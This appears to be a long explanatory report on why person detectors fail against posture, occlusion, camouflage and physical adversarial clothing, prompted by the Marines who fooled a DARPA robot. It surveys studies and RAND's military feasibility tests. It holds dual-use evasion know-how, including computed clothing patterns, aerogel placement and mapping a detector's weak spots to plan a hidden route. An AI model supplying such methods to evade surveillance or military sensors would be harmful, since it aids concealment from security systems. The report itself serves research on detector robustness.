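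The box is harder to classify because the camera captures almost nothing of the people inside it. Suppose one closed box in 10,000 on ordinary streets has somebody in it. The best possible detector working from single images would give each closed box a score of about 0.0001, and the right decision would be to report nothing. Training it on pictures of boxes labeled "person" would only make it report every box.

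On the seventh day, the box in the traffic circle had Marines in it. If the training data had included ordinary boxes, this would be concept shift, since the same picture now needed a different label. If the training data had no boxes, Chen and Xia's point applies, and we cannot tell from the data which kind of shift took place. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, makes the related argument that when two new settings need different decision rules, no method that learns only from the original data can guarantee a low error in both. A street with empty boxes and a street with occupied ones are two such settings.

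The fault may therefore lie in the task. Scharre told Task & Purpose that DARPA wanted to identify people in complex urban environments and to "sense people approaching the squad." Detecting visible people serves the first aim, but the second also requires noticing a box that has moved 300 meters closer. A system built to detect intruders might report anything that approaches, regardless of appearance, but it would then need a way to distinguish intruders from dogs and windblown trash.

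Much of this depends on what counts as one input. If x is a single image, the box hides the information any detector would need. If x is a minute of video, the creeping box is an unfamiliar input with an obvious correct label, much like the somersault. The usual explanation fits that case well.

The fir tree falls somewhere in between. Branches hide part of a person, and soldiers used them to fool people long before detectors existed. A still image taken from 200 meters away may show no sign of a Marine. At 20 meters, if Root's memory is accurate, at least a smile was visible, and a person watching the video would also see a tree walking. The book, as PetaPixel quotes it, describes these as tricks "a human would have easily seen through." That is believable for video at close range but less certain for distant still images. Researchers have since measured separately how much posture, occlusion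 and camouflage reduce detection.

Of the five Marines whose methods are public, only the two who somersaulted clearly fit the standard explanation. Whether it fits the other three depends on whether the robot compared images over time and how close it was when it could have detected them.

### Performance and competence

In a passage from his book quoted by Task & Purpose, Scharre draws a broader lesson from the story, that people have a tendency for "mistaking performance for competence." They see a machine do one task well and assume it has the wider abilities a person would need for that task. Someone who watched the robot detect walking Marines for a week might conclude it could recognize people.

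The phrase matches the title of a 2015 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. Brooks's first example was chess programs, which already played better than any human but could not explain why a kind of move was good or teach it to a beginner. He also discussed software that correctly labeled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. He argued that the software had no model of how the parts of a baby fit together, so it might give the same label to a grotesque collage of eyes and feet. A detector that responds to an upright outline but has no model of how bodies bend would have a similar weakness.

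Brooks returned to the theme in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). In a later post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he generalized it into the rule that observers of an AI system usually overestimate what else it can do. He added that unless people tightly restrict where a system operates, it will keep encountering rare cases that take decades to find and fix. His example was driving, where people use knowledge unrelated to driving to deal with plastic bags and tumbleweeds blowing across the road.

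The distinction between competence and performance is older, and people can also use it to defend the machine. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone traces it to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used competence to mean what a system knows and performance to mean what it does. Fluent speakers know the grammar of their language but stumble over long sentences because their memory is limited. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float. Firestone concludes that a failure is weak evidence of missing knowledge until researchers have ruled out other causes. Sometimes they can. A chimpanzee that grew up with human signers learned some words of sign language but never its grammar, so its vocal tract was not the only reason it failed to speak.

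By this standard, the contest is an unfair test of learned detectors in general. The robot may have lacked any knowledge of tumbling people, but its designers had trained it on six days of people walking, while a human sentry has years of experience with bodies, boxes and trees. The result therefore shows little about what a similar network could do after training on people in thousands of postures.

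The human side of the comparison is untested too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Nobody has reported asking a Marine to watch the robot's camera feed and raise an alert whenever a person approached. The Marine might also have ignored a cardboard box for the first hundred meters.

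This defense is little comfort to a squad that has to rely on the robot it was given, but it does affect how researchers should design experiments. To learn whether detectors in general have this weakness or only this one does, they need to test models trained on many kinds of people, and vary posture and concealment one at a time.

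## Laboratory experiments on posture, hiding and camouflage

Since at least 2018, researchers have measured how well detectors and image classifiers work on unusual postures, partly hidden people and camouflage, usually changing one of these at a time. The experiments used yoga poses, parked cars and camouflage suits rather than the Marines' somersaults, box and fir tree, so they apply to the contest only by analogy. The results still help separate the tricks that exploited one narrowly trained robot from those that would probably work on a detector in 2026.

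### Somersaults and other unusual postures

At roughly the time of the contest, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested image classifiers on familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. They rendered 3D computer models of 30 objects common in traffic, such as school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, against a plain background. Inception-v3, a popular classifier, named the object correctly in 83 percent of the pictures rendered from ordinary angles. When the researchers placed the objects at random distances and rotations, it was right only 3.09 percent of the time for the median object.

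Rotating an object by eight to ten degrees was sometimes enough to change a correct classification into a wrong one. The failures also carried over to other models. For example, 75.5 percent of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs.

The 3 percent figure overstates the effect of rotation, because many of the random positions also put the object far from the camera, which made it look small. Also, none of the 30 objects was a person. But the confidence scores fit well with what happened at the traffic circle. The typical score was 0.41 for a right answer and 0.21 for a wrong one. A robot with a threshold between the two would have discarded many of its answers about strange poses and reported nothing in those cases.

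Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding the strange poses of their 30 objects to the training data, but this did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same kinds in such poses. Training DARPA's detector on footage of a few tumbling Marines might therefore not have fixed it.

Part of the problem is that many detectors learn from COCO, a public collection of everyday pictures in which most people are upright. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), a paper on detecting people by the light their clothing reflects, puts the share at about 85 percent.

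The experiment most like the six days of walking comes from rescue robotics. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, using a color camera, a thermal camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They trained ten detectors on the full data, then the same ten again without the people lying down. They scored each by average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, over all thresholds. Scores run from 0 to 100. The table gives results for six of the ten detectors.

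| Detector | Sensors | Lying people, full training | Lying people, none in training | Walking people, full training | Walking people, no lying people in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 23.8 | 0.1 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 22.1 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, color | 22.3 | 0.2 | 62.6 | 71.0 |
| Thermal PointPainting | Lidar, thermal | 2.9 | 0.0 | 62.3 | 56.5 |
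| Tri-BEVFusion | All three | 19.3 | 0.2 | 71.0 | 69.4 |
| PaintFusion | All three | 18.4 | 0.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

When the training data included no lying people, none of the ten detectors scored above 0.3 on lying people. Scores for walking people rose by about one point on average, so a developer who tested only on walkers would not have noticed the problem. PaintFusion's overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4.

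The extra sensors did not help. A person lying down is as warm as one standing up and reflects laser pulses just as well, but the detectors had learned to use those signals only from examples of people in other postures. Even with infrared or lidar, DARPA's robot could have failed in the same way if its software learned from the same six days of walking.

Two details make the result less dramatic than it looks. First, the detectors had to place a three-dimensional box that overlapped the true one by at least half. A standing person might fill a box 0.6 by 0.6 by 1.75 meters, and a lying person one 1.75 meters long, 0.6 wide and 0.4 high. If a detector put the upright box on the lying person, the two would share only about 16 percent of their combined volume, and the detection would count as a miss. A sentry robot that made this mistake would still have raised an alert. Second, Kramer and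 colleagues write of removing "lying instances", which could mean whole recordings or only the labels. If they removed only the labels, the training would have taught the detectors to treat people on the ground as background, which is harsher than never showing them any.

Less extreme postures also cause misses. Gritt Robotics, whose robots work on solar construction sites, needs to detect workers who kneel, squat or bend over. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, its researchers Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes several times, changing the figures' postures but not their positions, the lighting or the surroundings. YOLO11s, a recent small detector, found 54.6 percent of the 968 figures when they were standing. When the same figures took up postures from real site footage, that share fell by about 17 percentage points.

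Crouching people are also shorter in the picture, which could explain the drop. To check, the researchers picked out 130 figures that stood clear of the others and of the picture's edges. The gap for these was 29 points, and it was still 18 after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of the crouching ones. So size explains some of the effect, but posture seems to matter too. A somersaulting Marine is both shorter than a walking one and shaped differently.

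These figures come from a weak detector, which the researchers had adapted to construction sites using only 200 photographs. Swapping one set of computer-drawn people for another changed its detection rate by 17 points, as much as changing posture did. A second detector, OWLv2, which searches for objects a user names in words and had not been adapted to construction sites, lost 14.7 points on the same change of posture.

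Agarwal and colleagues also found a reason why collecting more footage may not help. Companies often label their images with software and discard examples with low confidence scores. In the company's process, people in low postures passed this filter 26 to 66 percent as often as others, depending on how the researchers identified the postures, and made up about 2 percent of the remaining examples.

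*Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that detectors trained on street scenes missed pedestrians significantly more often when their legs were together than when they were apart. This is some of the best evidence that detectors rely on the outline of a striding person, one of the shortcuts that could explain the robot's failure. The finding is only a correlation, though, and people with their legs together may also tend to stand in more crowded or shadier places.

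By late 2026, detectors trained on broad data did much better. *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (Cao, 2026) compares three detectors: the standard YOLO11m, trained on COCO; SAM 3, a much larger model that outlines any object a user names; and a version of YOLO11m that Cao retrained with rotated pictures, yoga poses, crowds and other hard cases.

| Test | Standard YOLO11m | SAM 3 | Retrained YOLO11m |
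|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, COCO photographs | About 62 | 65.6 | 59.3 |
| Average precision, same photographs upside down | 27.1 | 51.6 | 56.2 |
| People found in yoga poses | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures without people that set off a false alarm | 3.6% | 11.5% | 10.9% |

The standard YOLO11m detector lost more than half its score when Cao turned the photographs upside down. But turning a photograph also turns the street, the sky and the furniture, whereas a tumbling Marine is upside down in a normal scene. The yoga pictures are closer to the Marine's situation. The person's torso was past horizontal in about a fifth of them, yet the standard detector found 95.2 percent of the people across all the yoga pictures.

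The retrained detector also found 96 to 98 percent of people in acrobatics and martial arts, which are probably the closest any of these tests comes to a somersault. Its perfect score on yoga is less impressive, because its training data included other pictures from the same yoga collection. But the retrained detector also raised false alarms in three times as many pictures without people as the standard version. SAM 3 had a similar false-alarm rate and ran 38 times slower, which would be a serious handicap on a robot.

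Retraining also worked in a smaller test. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a small YOLO model fine-tuned on indoor scenes in which some people were lying or sitting on the floor. On 237 test images, the model detected 96 percent of the people in abnormal poses and 98 percent of the others.

Broad training data has therefore closed most of the gap for people who are in plain view and fairly large in the picture. A gap remains for small or crouching figures, and for detectors whose training data left out the posture in question. Judging by these numbers, the somersault is the trick least likely to work today.

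### People behind things and under them

Parked cars often hide pedestrians, so developers of driverless cars have studied occlusion closely. In a survey of road datasets, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes CityPersons, a standard test collection for driverless cars from 2017. The CityPersons annotators drew two rectangles for each person. The first covers the full body, including any hidden part, and the second covers only the visible part. Dividing the second area by the first gives the fraction of the person in view.

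*Beyond Overall Accuracy* compares how often detectors trained on CityPersons missed people depending on which joints were hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, a hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The increase was 12.2 points for a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points for a hidden eye, ear or nose.

The result suggests that a low wall is better cover against such a detector than a hat and a mask, but it does not prove that legs matter most to a detector. An obstacle that covers the hips, such as a car, usually covers everything below them, while a pedestrian's eyes can be hidden just because the pedestrian has turned around. The study also found that detectors missed people less often from behind than from the front.

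Newer designs reduce these misses. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) maps where two detectors respond in an image. The older detector responded weakly or not at all to pedestrians behind obstacles, while the new one still detected them with high confidence. These are selected examples, so they show that a detector can find a partly visible body but not how often it does.

Another approach compares two estimates of a pedestrian's distance to work out whether something is hiding part of them. The first is based on the pedestrian's apparent height, since people look shorter when they are farther away. The second is the distance to the nearest surface in that part of the image. The two estimates differ when an obstacle hides part of the pedestrian, because the visible part is shorter and the nearest surface is the obstacle. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), the estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 meters for a fully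 visible pedestrian, but 20.8 and 13.6 meters for a partly hidden one. The method needs a detection to start from, so it can't find someone the detector has missed.

Experiments usually limit how much of a person may be hidden. *Occlusion for Free* adds artificial obstacles to its training images only if more than half of the pedestrian stays visible. Kramer and colleagues did not score people if someone closer covered at least half of them in the camera image, or if fewer than five laser points landed on them. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* sorts missed pedestrians by cause, such as being blocked by objects or other people, so that developers can distinguish these misses from failures to detect someone in plain view.

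This makes sense for comparing detectors, because it would be unfair to penalize one for missing a person it had no means of detecting. But the measurements therefore don't cover cases like the cardboard box. An annotator labeling a still picture of the traffic circle would not have drawn a rectangle around the box that hid the two Marines, so a detector that ignored the box would have scored perfectly on that picture.

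When nothing of a person is visible, the remaining evidence is that an object has moved. How easily a camera can pick this up depends on the direction of movement. Suppose the box is one meter wide and the camera's pictures are 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. The width of the box in the picture is then

width in pixels ≈ 1,660 × width in meters ÷ distance in meters

At 50 meters, the box is about 33 pixels wide. If the Marines carry it sideways at a quarter of a meter per second, it moves about 8 pixels per second in the image, which simple software can detect by subtracting one frame from another. If they carry it straight toward the camera at the same speed, it stays in the same place in the image and grows by less than a fiftieth of a pixel per frame, at ten frames a second. It grows by less than two pixels in the first ten seconds, but after 100 seconds it is 25 meters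 away and appears twice as wide.

A system that compared only neighboring frames might therefore miss the approach, while one that compared the scene with a picture from two minutes earlier would almost certainly detect it. Two Marines laughing inside the box would also make it wobble, and a wobble of three centimeters at 50 meters shifts the box's edges by a pixel. Comparing pictures is easy for a robot parked in a traffic circle. It is much harder for a robot that moves with a squad, because everything in its pictures shifts and the software first has to correct for the robot's own motion.

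### Foliage and camouflage

The fir tree's branches covered part of the Marine (occlusion) and also looked like vegetation (camouflage). For years, research on camouflage in images was mostly about animals. COD10K, a 2020 collection of 10,000 images, became a standard test, along with the smaller collections CAMO (1,250 images) and NC4K (4,121). In these tests, a model must outline a hidden object pixel by pixel.

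Velesaca, Mero and colleagues note in *Camo-M3FD* that camouflaged people are rare in these collections, and that the outlines in some of the military pictures include weapons as well as the soldiers holding them. In *Research on Camouflaged Human Target Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science modified a YOLO detector to suppress the background and respond more to camouflaged people.

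In 2026, Velesaca and colleagues released a collection of 614 image pairs showing pedestrians who blend into their surroundings. Each pair has an ordinary photograph and a thermal image of the same scene. Ten of the models they tested took one kind of image at a time, and nine of these did better with thermal images. The table gives a score that reaches 1 when the model's outline matches the true one exactly.

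| Model | Ordinary photographs | Thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| BGNet | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| PCNet | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BASNet | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| SINet-v2 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| OCENet | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| HitNet | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| EAMNet | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The best model, AVNet, scored 0.40 with ordinary photographs and 0.53 when it combined them with thermal images. Thermal images help because clothes that match a wall's color usually don't match its temperature. But even the best score is far below 1, although every picture contains a person.

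These pedestrians were also less well hidden than the word "camouflaged" suggests. The researchers scored each picture for how closely the person resembled the background in color and at the edges, and discarded only pictures that scored more than one standard deviation below the median. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would have removed about one picture in six, those with the most conspicuous people. Most of the people who remained were probably not trying to hide. The test set has only 61 pairs, too few to rank models that perform similarly.

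A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that a robot would have missed the person. A model that marks a pedestrian's head and chest but not the legs has still detected the person, even though its outline scores poorly. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tested detectors on 303 pictures of military vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage materials. The vehicles were mostly close and easy to locate, but it was difficult to tell one type from another. That distinction matters for choosing targets but not for noticing that something is approaching.

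Real branches hide a warm body from a thermal camera better than matching clothes do, because leaves block much of the heat. In a field trial by the Czech University of Defence, 23 soldiers and military students looked for mortars, a vehicle and decoys, some under cut vegetation or netting, at distances of about 180 to 360 meters. They searched first with the naked eye and then with six instruments, with up to three minutes for each. Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* that the thermal sight was effective at revealing people and vehicles behind vegetation and camouflage materials. Because the observers were human, the trial shows that the heat signal was detectable but doesn't show that an automated detector would have found it.

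### The same soldiers, shown to people and to a detector

Testing the book's claim that a human would easily have seen through the Marines' tricks requires a direct comparison between people and detectors. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization that works for the country's military, ran the closest experiment to this. In *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (2022), they proposed saving money on camouflage trials by using a YOLO detector's confidence score in place of human observers, then checked whether the score agreed with real observers.

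Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, digitally inserted a man in a camouflage suit at many positions in two photographs, one of Dutch dunes with bushes and one of an Amsterdam street. They ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, on each 1,000-pixel-wide picture. In an experiment with a gray suit, the average confidence score reached 0.8 when the man was about 60 pixels tall in the dunes and about 40 in the city. In pictures this wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a man appears that tall at roughly 25 and 38 meters, respectively.

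They then dressed the man in suits with colors taken from the dunes or from the city. The average score was 0.63 when the colors matched the scene and 0.77 when they did not. Six observers looked at 64 of these pictures, four times each, and pressed a key when they found the man. A second task measured how far from the man they could look and still recognize him out of the corner of their eye.

Pictures that were hard for people were largely hard for the detector too. When the detector's score was lower, the observers took longer to find the man (a correlation of −0.65) and had to look at a point closer to him to recognize him (0.76). This supports the idea that ordinary camouflage works on both for similar reasons. It also fits Root's recollection that some uniforms blended into the background for the drones in a related trial.

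But the observers failed to find the man in only 0.3 percent of trials, and they usually needed between half a second and two seconds. That left the detector little room to beat them at finding people. Its advantage was that it could score the man at every plausible position in a scene, which would take human observers far too long.

One suit, with a blotchy, high-contrast pattern in the colors of the dunes, fooled the detector much more than the observers. In the city, the detector's score for the suit unexpectedly rose as the man wearing it moved farther away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that at close range, the dark blotches made parts of the body, such as an arm, seem to be missing. At a distance, the blotches blurred together and the normal outline came back. The detector seemed to need most of the body, whereas people can recognize a person from a small part of it.

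This is probably the most useful laboratory result for understanding the fir tree disguise. Branches also visually break a body into pieces, most clearly at close range. If DARPA's detector depended on a complete outline in the same way, getting closer would not have made the Marine easier to detect, even with his smile visible.

The researchers also filmed a man in a Dutch woodland uniform and helmet walking through a forest for 59 seconds. The detector treated each frame as a separate picture and found him in the great majority of them. Its scores dropped when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree, and it missed him for a while when he squatted, though he had no disguise beyond his uniform.

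The same six observers looked at 14 frames from the film, for which the detector's scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.97. They found the man in all but 0.6 percent of trials, typically in half to three-quarters of a second. This time, their search times weren't clearly related to the detector's scores, perhaps because he was always easy for them to find. The experiment didn't include the frames in which the detector missed him completely, though people would probably have found him in those too.

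The observers had a large advantage over a sentry, because they knew that every picture contained exactly one person and only had to say where. A Marine on guard might look at an empty street for hours, and would have to decide whether anyone was there. Two of the six observers had co-written the study, and none had a military background. The detector also had an advantage. In the pictures with the inserted man, the researchers accepted any detection that scored above 0.0001, a threshold too low for any squad to use outdoors.

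Humans also do better than vision networks when the subject seen from an odd viewpoint is an object rather than a person. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested how well people and five leading vision networks could name objects in pictures. Both were nearly perfect when the objects were upright. Four of the networks made no mistakes, and the people scored 98 percent. When the objects were in unusual poses, people who could look for as long as they liked clearly did better than the networks.

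Scharre's comparison with humans is therefore well supported for the somersaults, at least against detectors of that time, and has some support for the branches at close range. These experiments don't test it for the cardboard box, because part of the person was always visible.

### From test pictures to an approaching opponent

Nearly all these results come from still images, so they probably understate how well detectors would perform in a well-designed system. Movement usually reveals a camouflaged person, both to people and to machines that compare frames. Van der Burg and colleagues studied still images because camouflage is most likely to succeed in them. The Marines had to keep moving to win, so a robot that used motion well should have done better than these experiments suggest.

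Researchers often choose thresholds and test detectors on images from the same places, which also makes the detectors look better than they would be in the field. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested detectors on mountain search photographs from 15 locations they had not been trained on. None of them kept to its false-alarm target on its own. A YOLO detector set to allow 0.5 false detections per frame produced 0.86, even when the researchers counted only its 16 highest-scoring boxes in each frame. When they set it to allow 1.0, it produced 1.63. A squad that took such a detector somewhere new would have to accept the extra false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more people.

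The people in these collections also had no reason to evade a detector. Pedestrians in CityPersons stood behind cars because they were crossing the road, and the workers knelt to tighten bolts. The miss rates are therefore averages over ordinary behavior, whereas an opponent would look for the detector's worst case.

The Dutch experiment suggests how much such an opponent could gain. The man's suit and posture stayed the same within each set of pictures, but the detector's score changed a great deal as he moved from side to side. The software responded strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others equally far from the camera. Anyone with a photograph of the ground and a free copy of a similar detector could map these weak spots in advance and plan a route through them. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest using the software to predict the best hiding places.

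## Physical trials of computed patterns and simple covers

An opponent with a copy of a detector can use it to design clothing as well as to choose hiding places. An adversarial pattern is a printed or worn pattern computed to make a particular kind of model fail. Researchers have tested such patterns on real people since 2019, and have measured the results far better than anyone measured how well the Marines' cardboard box worked. Their trials help show when beating a detector takes expertise and when it takes only material at hand.

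### How a computed pattern works

Software computes an adversarial pattern by adjusting it over many pictures of people until the detector's scores for them fall. The network's internal values, which ordinary training would change, stay fixed.

The maker therefore needs a model to compute the pattern against. With the actual detector, the software can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the score (a "white-box" attack). Without it, the maker has to use a substitute and hope that the pattern also works on the real detector (a "black-box" attack). When it does, researchers say the pattern "transfers".

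A pattern that works on a screen can fail once printed, because printed colors differ, light changes and cloth creases. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured this loss of effectiveness for two older kinds of pattern. Pasting the patterns into digital pictures lowered YOLOv3's average confidence in the objects from 0.96 to 0.55, but printing them lowered it only to 0.88. For Faster R-CNN, another common detector, confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with the digital patterns and to 0.93 with the printed ones.

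### From a cardboard square to a full set of clothes

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a computed pattern, about 40 centimeters square, that a person holds in front of the body. In digital tests, YOLOv2 found only 26 percent of the people it had found without the pattern. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87 percent, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern and not from covering part of the body. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed copy. It seemed to work well when held in the right position, but they did not measure how often. The pattern worked poorly against another detector, Faster R-CNN.

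Patterns are harder to make work on cloth because it creases as the wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed people moving in checkerboard shirts to model the creases, then printed a pattern that allowed for them. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 64 percent of video frames indoors and 47 percent outdoors. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer of a shirt designed against it in 50 percent of frames indoors and 42 percent outdoors. A shirt printed with a recomputed version of the pattern by Thys and colleagues evaded YOLOv2 in only 19 percent of frames indoors and 17 percent outdoors.

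The T-shirt worked best within four meters of the camera and 20 degrees of head-on. Beyond seven meters, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. In digital tests, a shirt designed against one detector fooled the other only 10 to 13 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.7, which is high, so a user who chose a lower threshold would have detected the wearer more often.

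These rates are for single frames, and an intruder has to evade detection in many. Over all its trials, the T-shirt evaded YOLOv2 in 57 percent of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of evading it in ten in a row, a third of a second of video at 30 frames a second, would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4 percent. Consecutive frames are similar, so the true chance is higher, but the T-shirt would still have been a poor way to cross a traffic circle undetected.

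Newer patterns do much better, mainly because they cover more of the body. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had two actors turn in circles in a computed shirt and trousers. The detector Faster R-CNN missed them in 96 percent of the pictures. With any one of nine published defenses added, it still missed them in at least 65 percent. However, the researchers had computed the pattern against defended models. They also counted a detection as a miss if the rectangle drawn around the person was badly placed, although it would still have alerted a guard.

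A small pattern can work at very close range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car drove toward a pedestrian who had a sheet of A4 paper on the chest. YOLOv4-tiny detected the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank. With the computed pattern on the sheet, the detector missed the pedestrian for more than two seconds straight, but only once the car was within four meters.

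*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents clothes with a computed pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage. Several of the researchers are at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. In physical trials, the clothes evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time from most angles, while real camouflage clothing had almost no effect. In digital tests, the computed pattern's success rate fell from 96 percent at three meters to 61 percent at nine. The rate for a random camouflage pattern rose from 17 to 32 percent over the same distances, so the computed pattern's advantage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

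The exact distances depend on the camera. The T-shirt and camouflage researchers both shrank their pictures to 416 pixels square. With the same field of view, a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show the pattern in the same detail from about 4.6 times as far away, so the pattern might work at longer range.

Person detectors that use infrared cameras can also be fooled. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing with pieces of aerogel, an insulating material, attached either in computed positions or at random. Indoors, 36 randomly placed pieces raised YOLOv9's miss rate from 7 to 27 percent, and the computed placement raised it to 80 percent. Insulation could therefore give some protection even to someone who knew nothing about the detector, but computing the positions added much more.

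| Trial | Detector | Computed pattern | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, indoors (Xu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 64% | 19%, older pattern on a shirt |
| T-shirt, outdoors (Xu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 47% | 17%, older pattern on a shirt |
| Insulated clothes, indoors (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*) | YOLOv9, thermal | 80% | 27%, random placement; 7%, ordinary clothes |
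| Insulated clothes, outdoors (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*) | YOLOv9, thermal | 77% | 23%, random placement; 8%, ordinary clothes |

Researchers have also made clothes that evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes the trials, which involved five volunteers and 116 videos, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall.

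It remains hard to predict how well a pattern computed against one detector will work on another. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern against Faster R-CNN, filmed someone wearing the clothes from a drone, and reported that they also worked on other detectors. But in digital tests, a pattern computed against Faster R-CNN evaded YOLOv9 56 percent of the time, while one computed against YOLOv8 did so 14 percent of the time. A pattern made with the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues and repeated all over the clothes evaded YOLOv9 about 0.1 percent of the time. An opponent who guessed wrong about the detector could therefore get very little protection despite a lot of work.

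### RAND's tests for military use

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, studied whether an enemy could use such methods in a war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an enemy hiding something valuable from software that searches camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. They finished the research in August 2021, before most of the full-body clothing trials.

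Their first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars and dogs. They then altered the pictures to fool the network, assuming five different levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the network's internal values | 8% |
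| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The fully informed attack pushed the network's accuracy below the 10 percent expected from random guessing. Keeping the network's details secret helped surprisingly little. But the attackers could change every pixel of a digital picture, which nobody can do to a real scene, and they trained their substitute networks on pictures much like the target's. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

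RAND's researchers then tested printed patterns in the California desert. They attached the patterns to a Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They knew everything about the detectors they were attacking. The patterns had cut detection nearly to zero in digital tests. In the drone footage, they sometimes stopped the software from outlining the Jeep correctly, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

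Even below that height, the patterns did not really hide the Jeep. In the report's examples, the software marked it as two objects instead of one, so an observer would still know something was there.

In what is evidently the same test, however, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended (*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022). The two accounts may differ because they define success differently. Hartnett and colleagues looked for false detections on the pattern itself and missed objects nearby, while the report's successes were badly drawn outlines of the Jeep.

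Scale was probably the main problem. The researchers had computed one pattern to cover a square 48 meters across in satellite images, but they printed it on paper four feet wide. In a digital example, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. RAND concluded that hiding something from high-flying aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field.

The report also calculates the effect of a pattern that fools the detector in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second and with independent errors, the software would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which would be often enough to track it.

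RAND's researchers simulated metal reflectors one foot wide, which appear as bright spots in radar images. With a reflector on each vehicle, the detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56. Reflectors are also a poor way to hide vehicles because the bright spots would attract attention.

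The signals test is the closest RAND came to comparing a clever attack with a crude one. Software identified speakers of Mandarin from recordings with 82 percent accuracy. Computed noise, barely audible to a person, reduced accuracy to 70 percent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10 percent reduced it to 32 percent.

That comparison favors the crude methods somewhat, because the computed noise was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. The crude changes were also easier to spot afterward. But the computed noise stopped working when the researchers sent it over a radio, whereas static and poor sound quality are common on radio anyway.

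RAND studied sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' outputs into one decision, by examining an accident instead of running an experiment. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By RAND's account, two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

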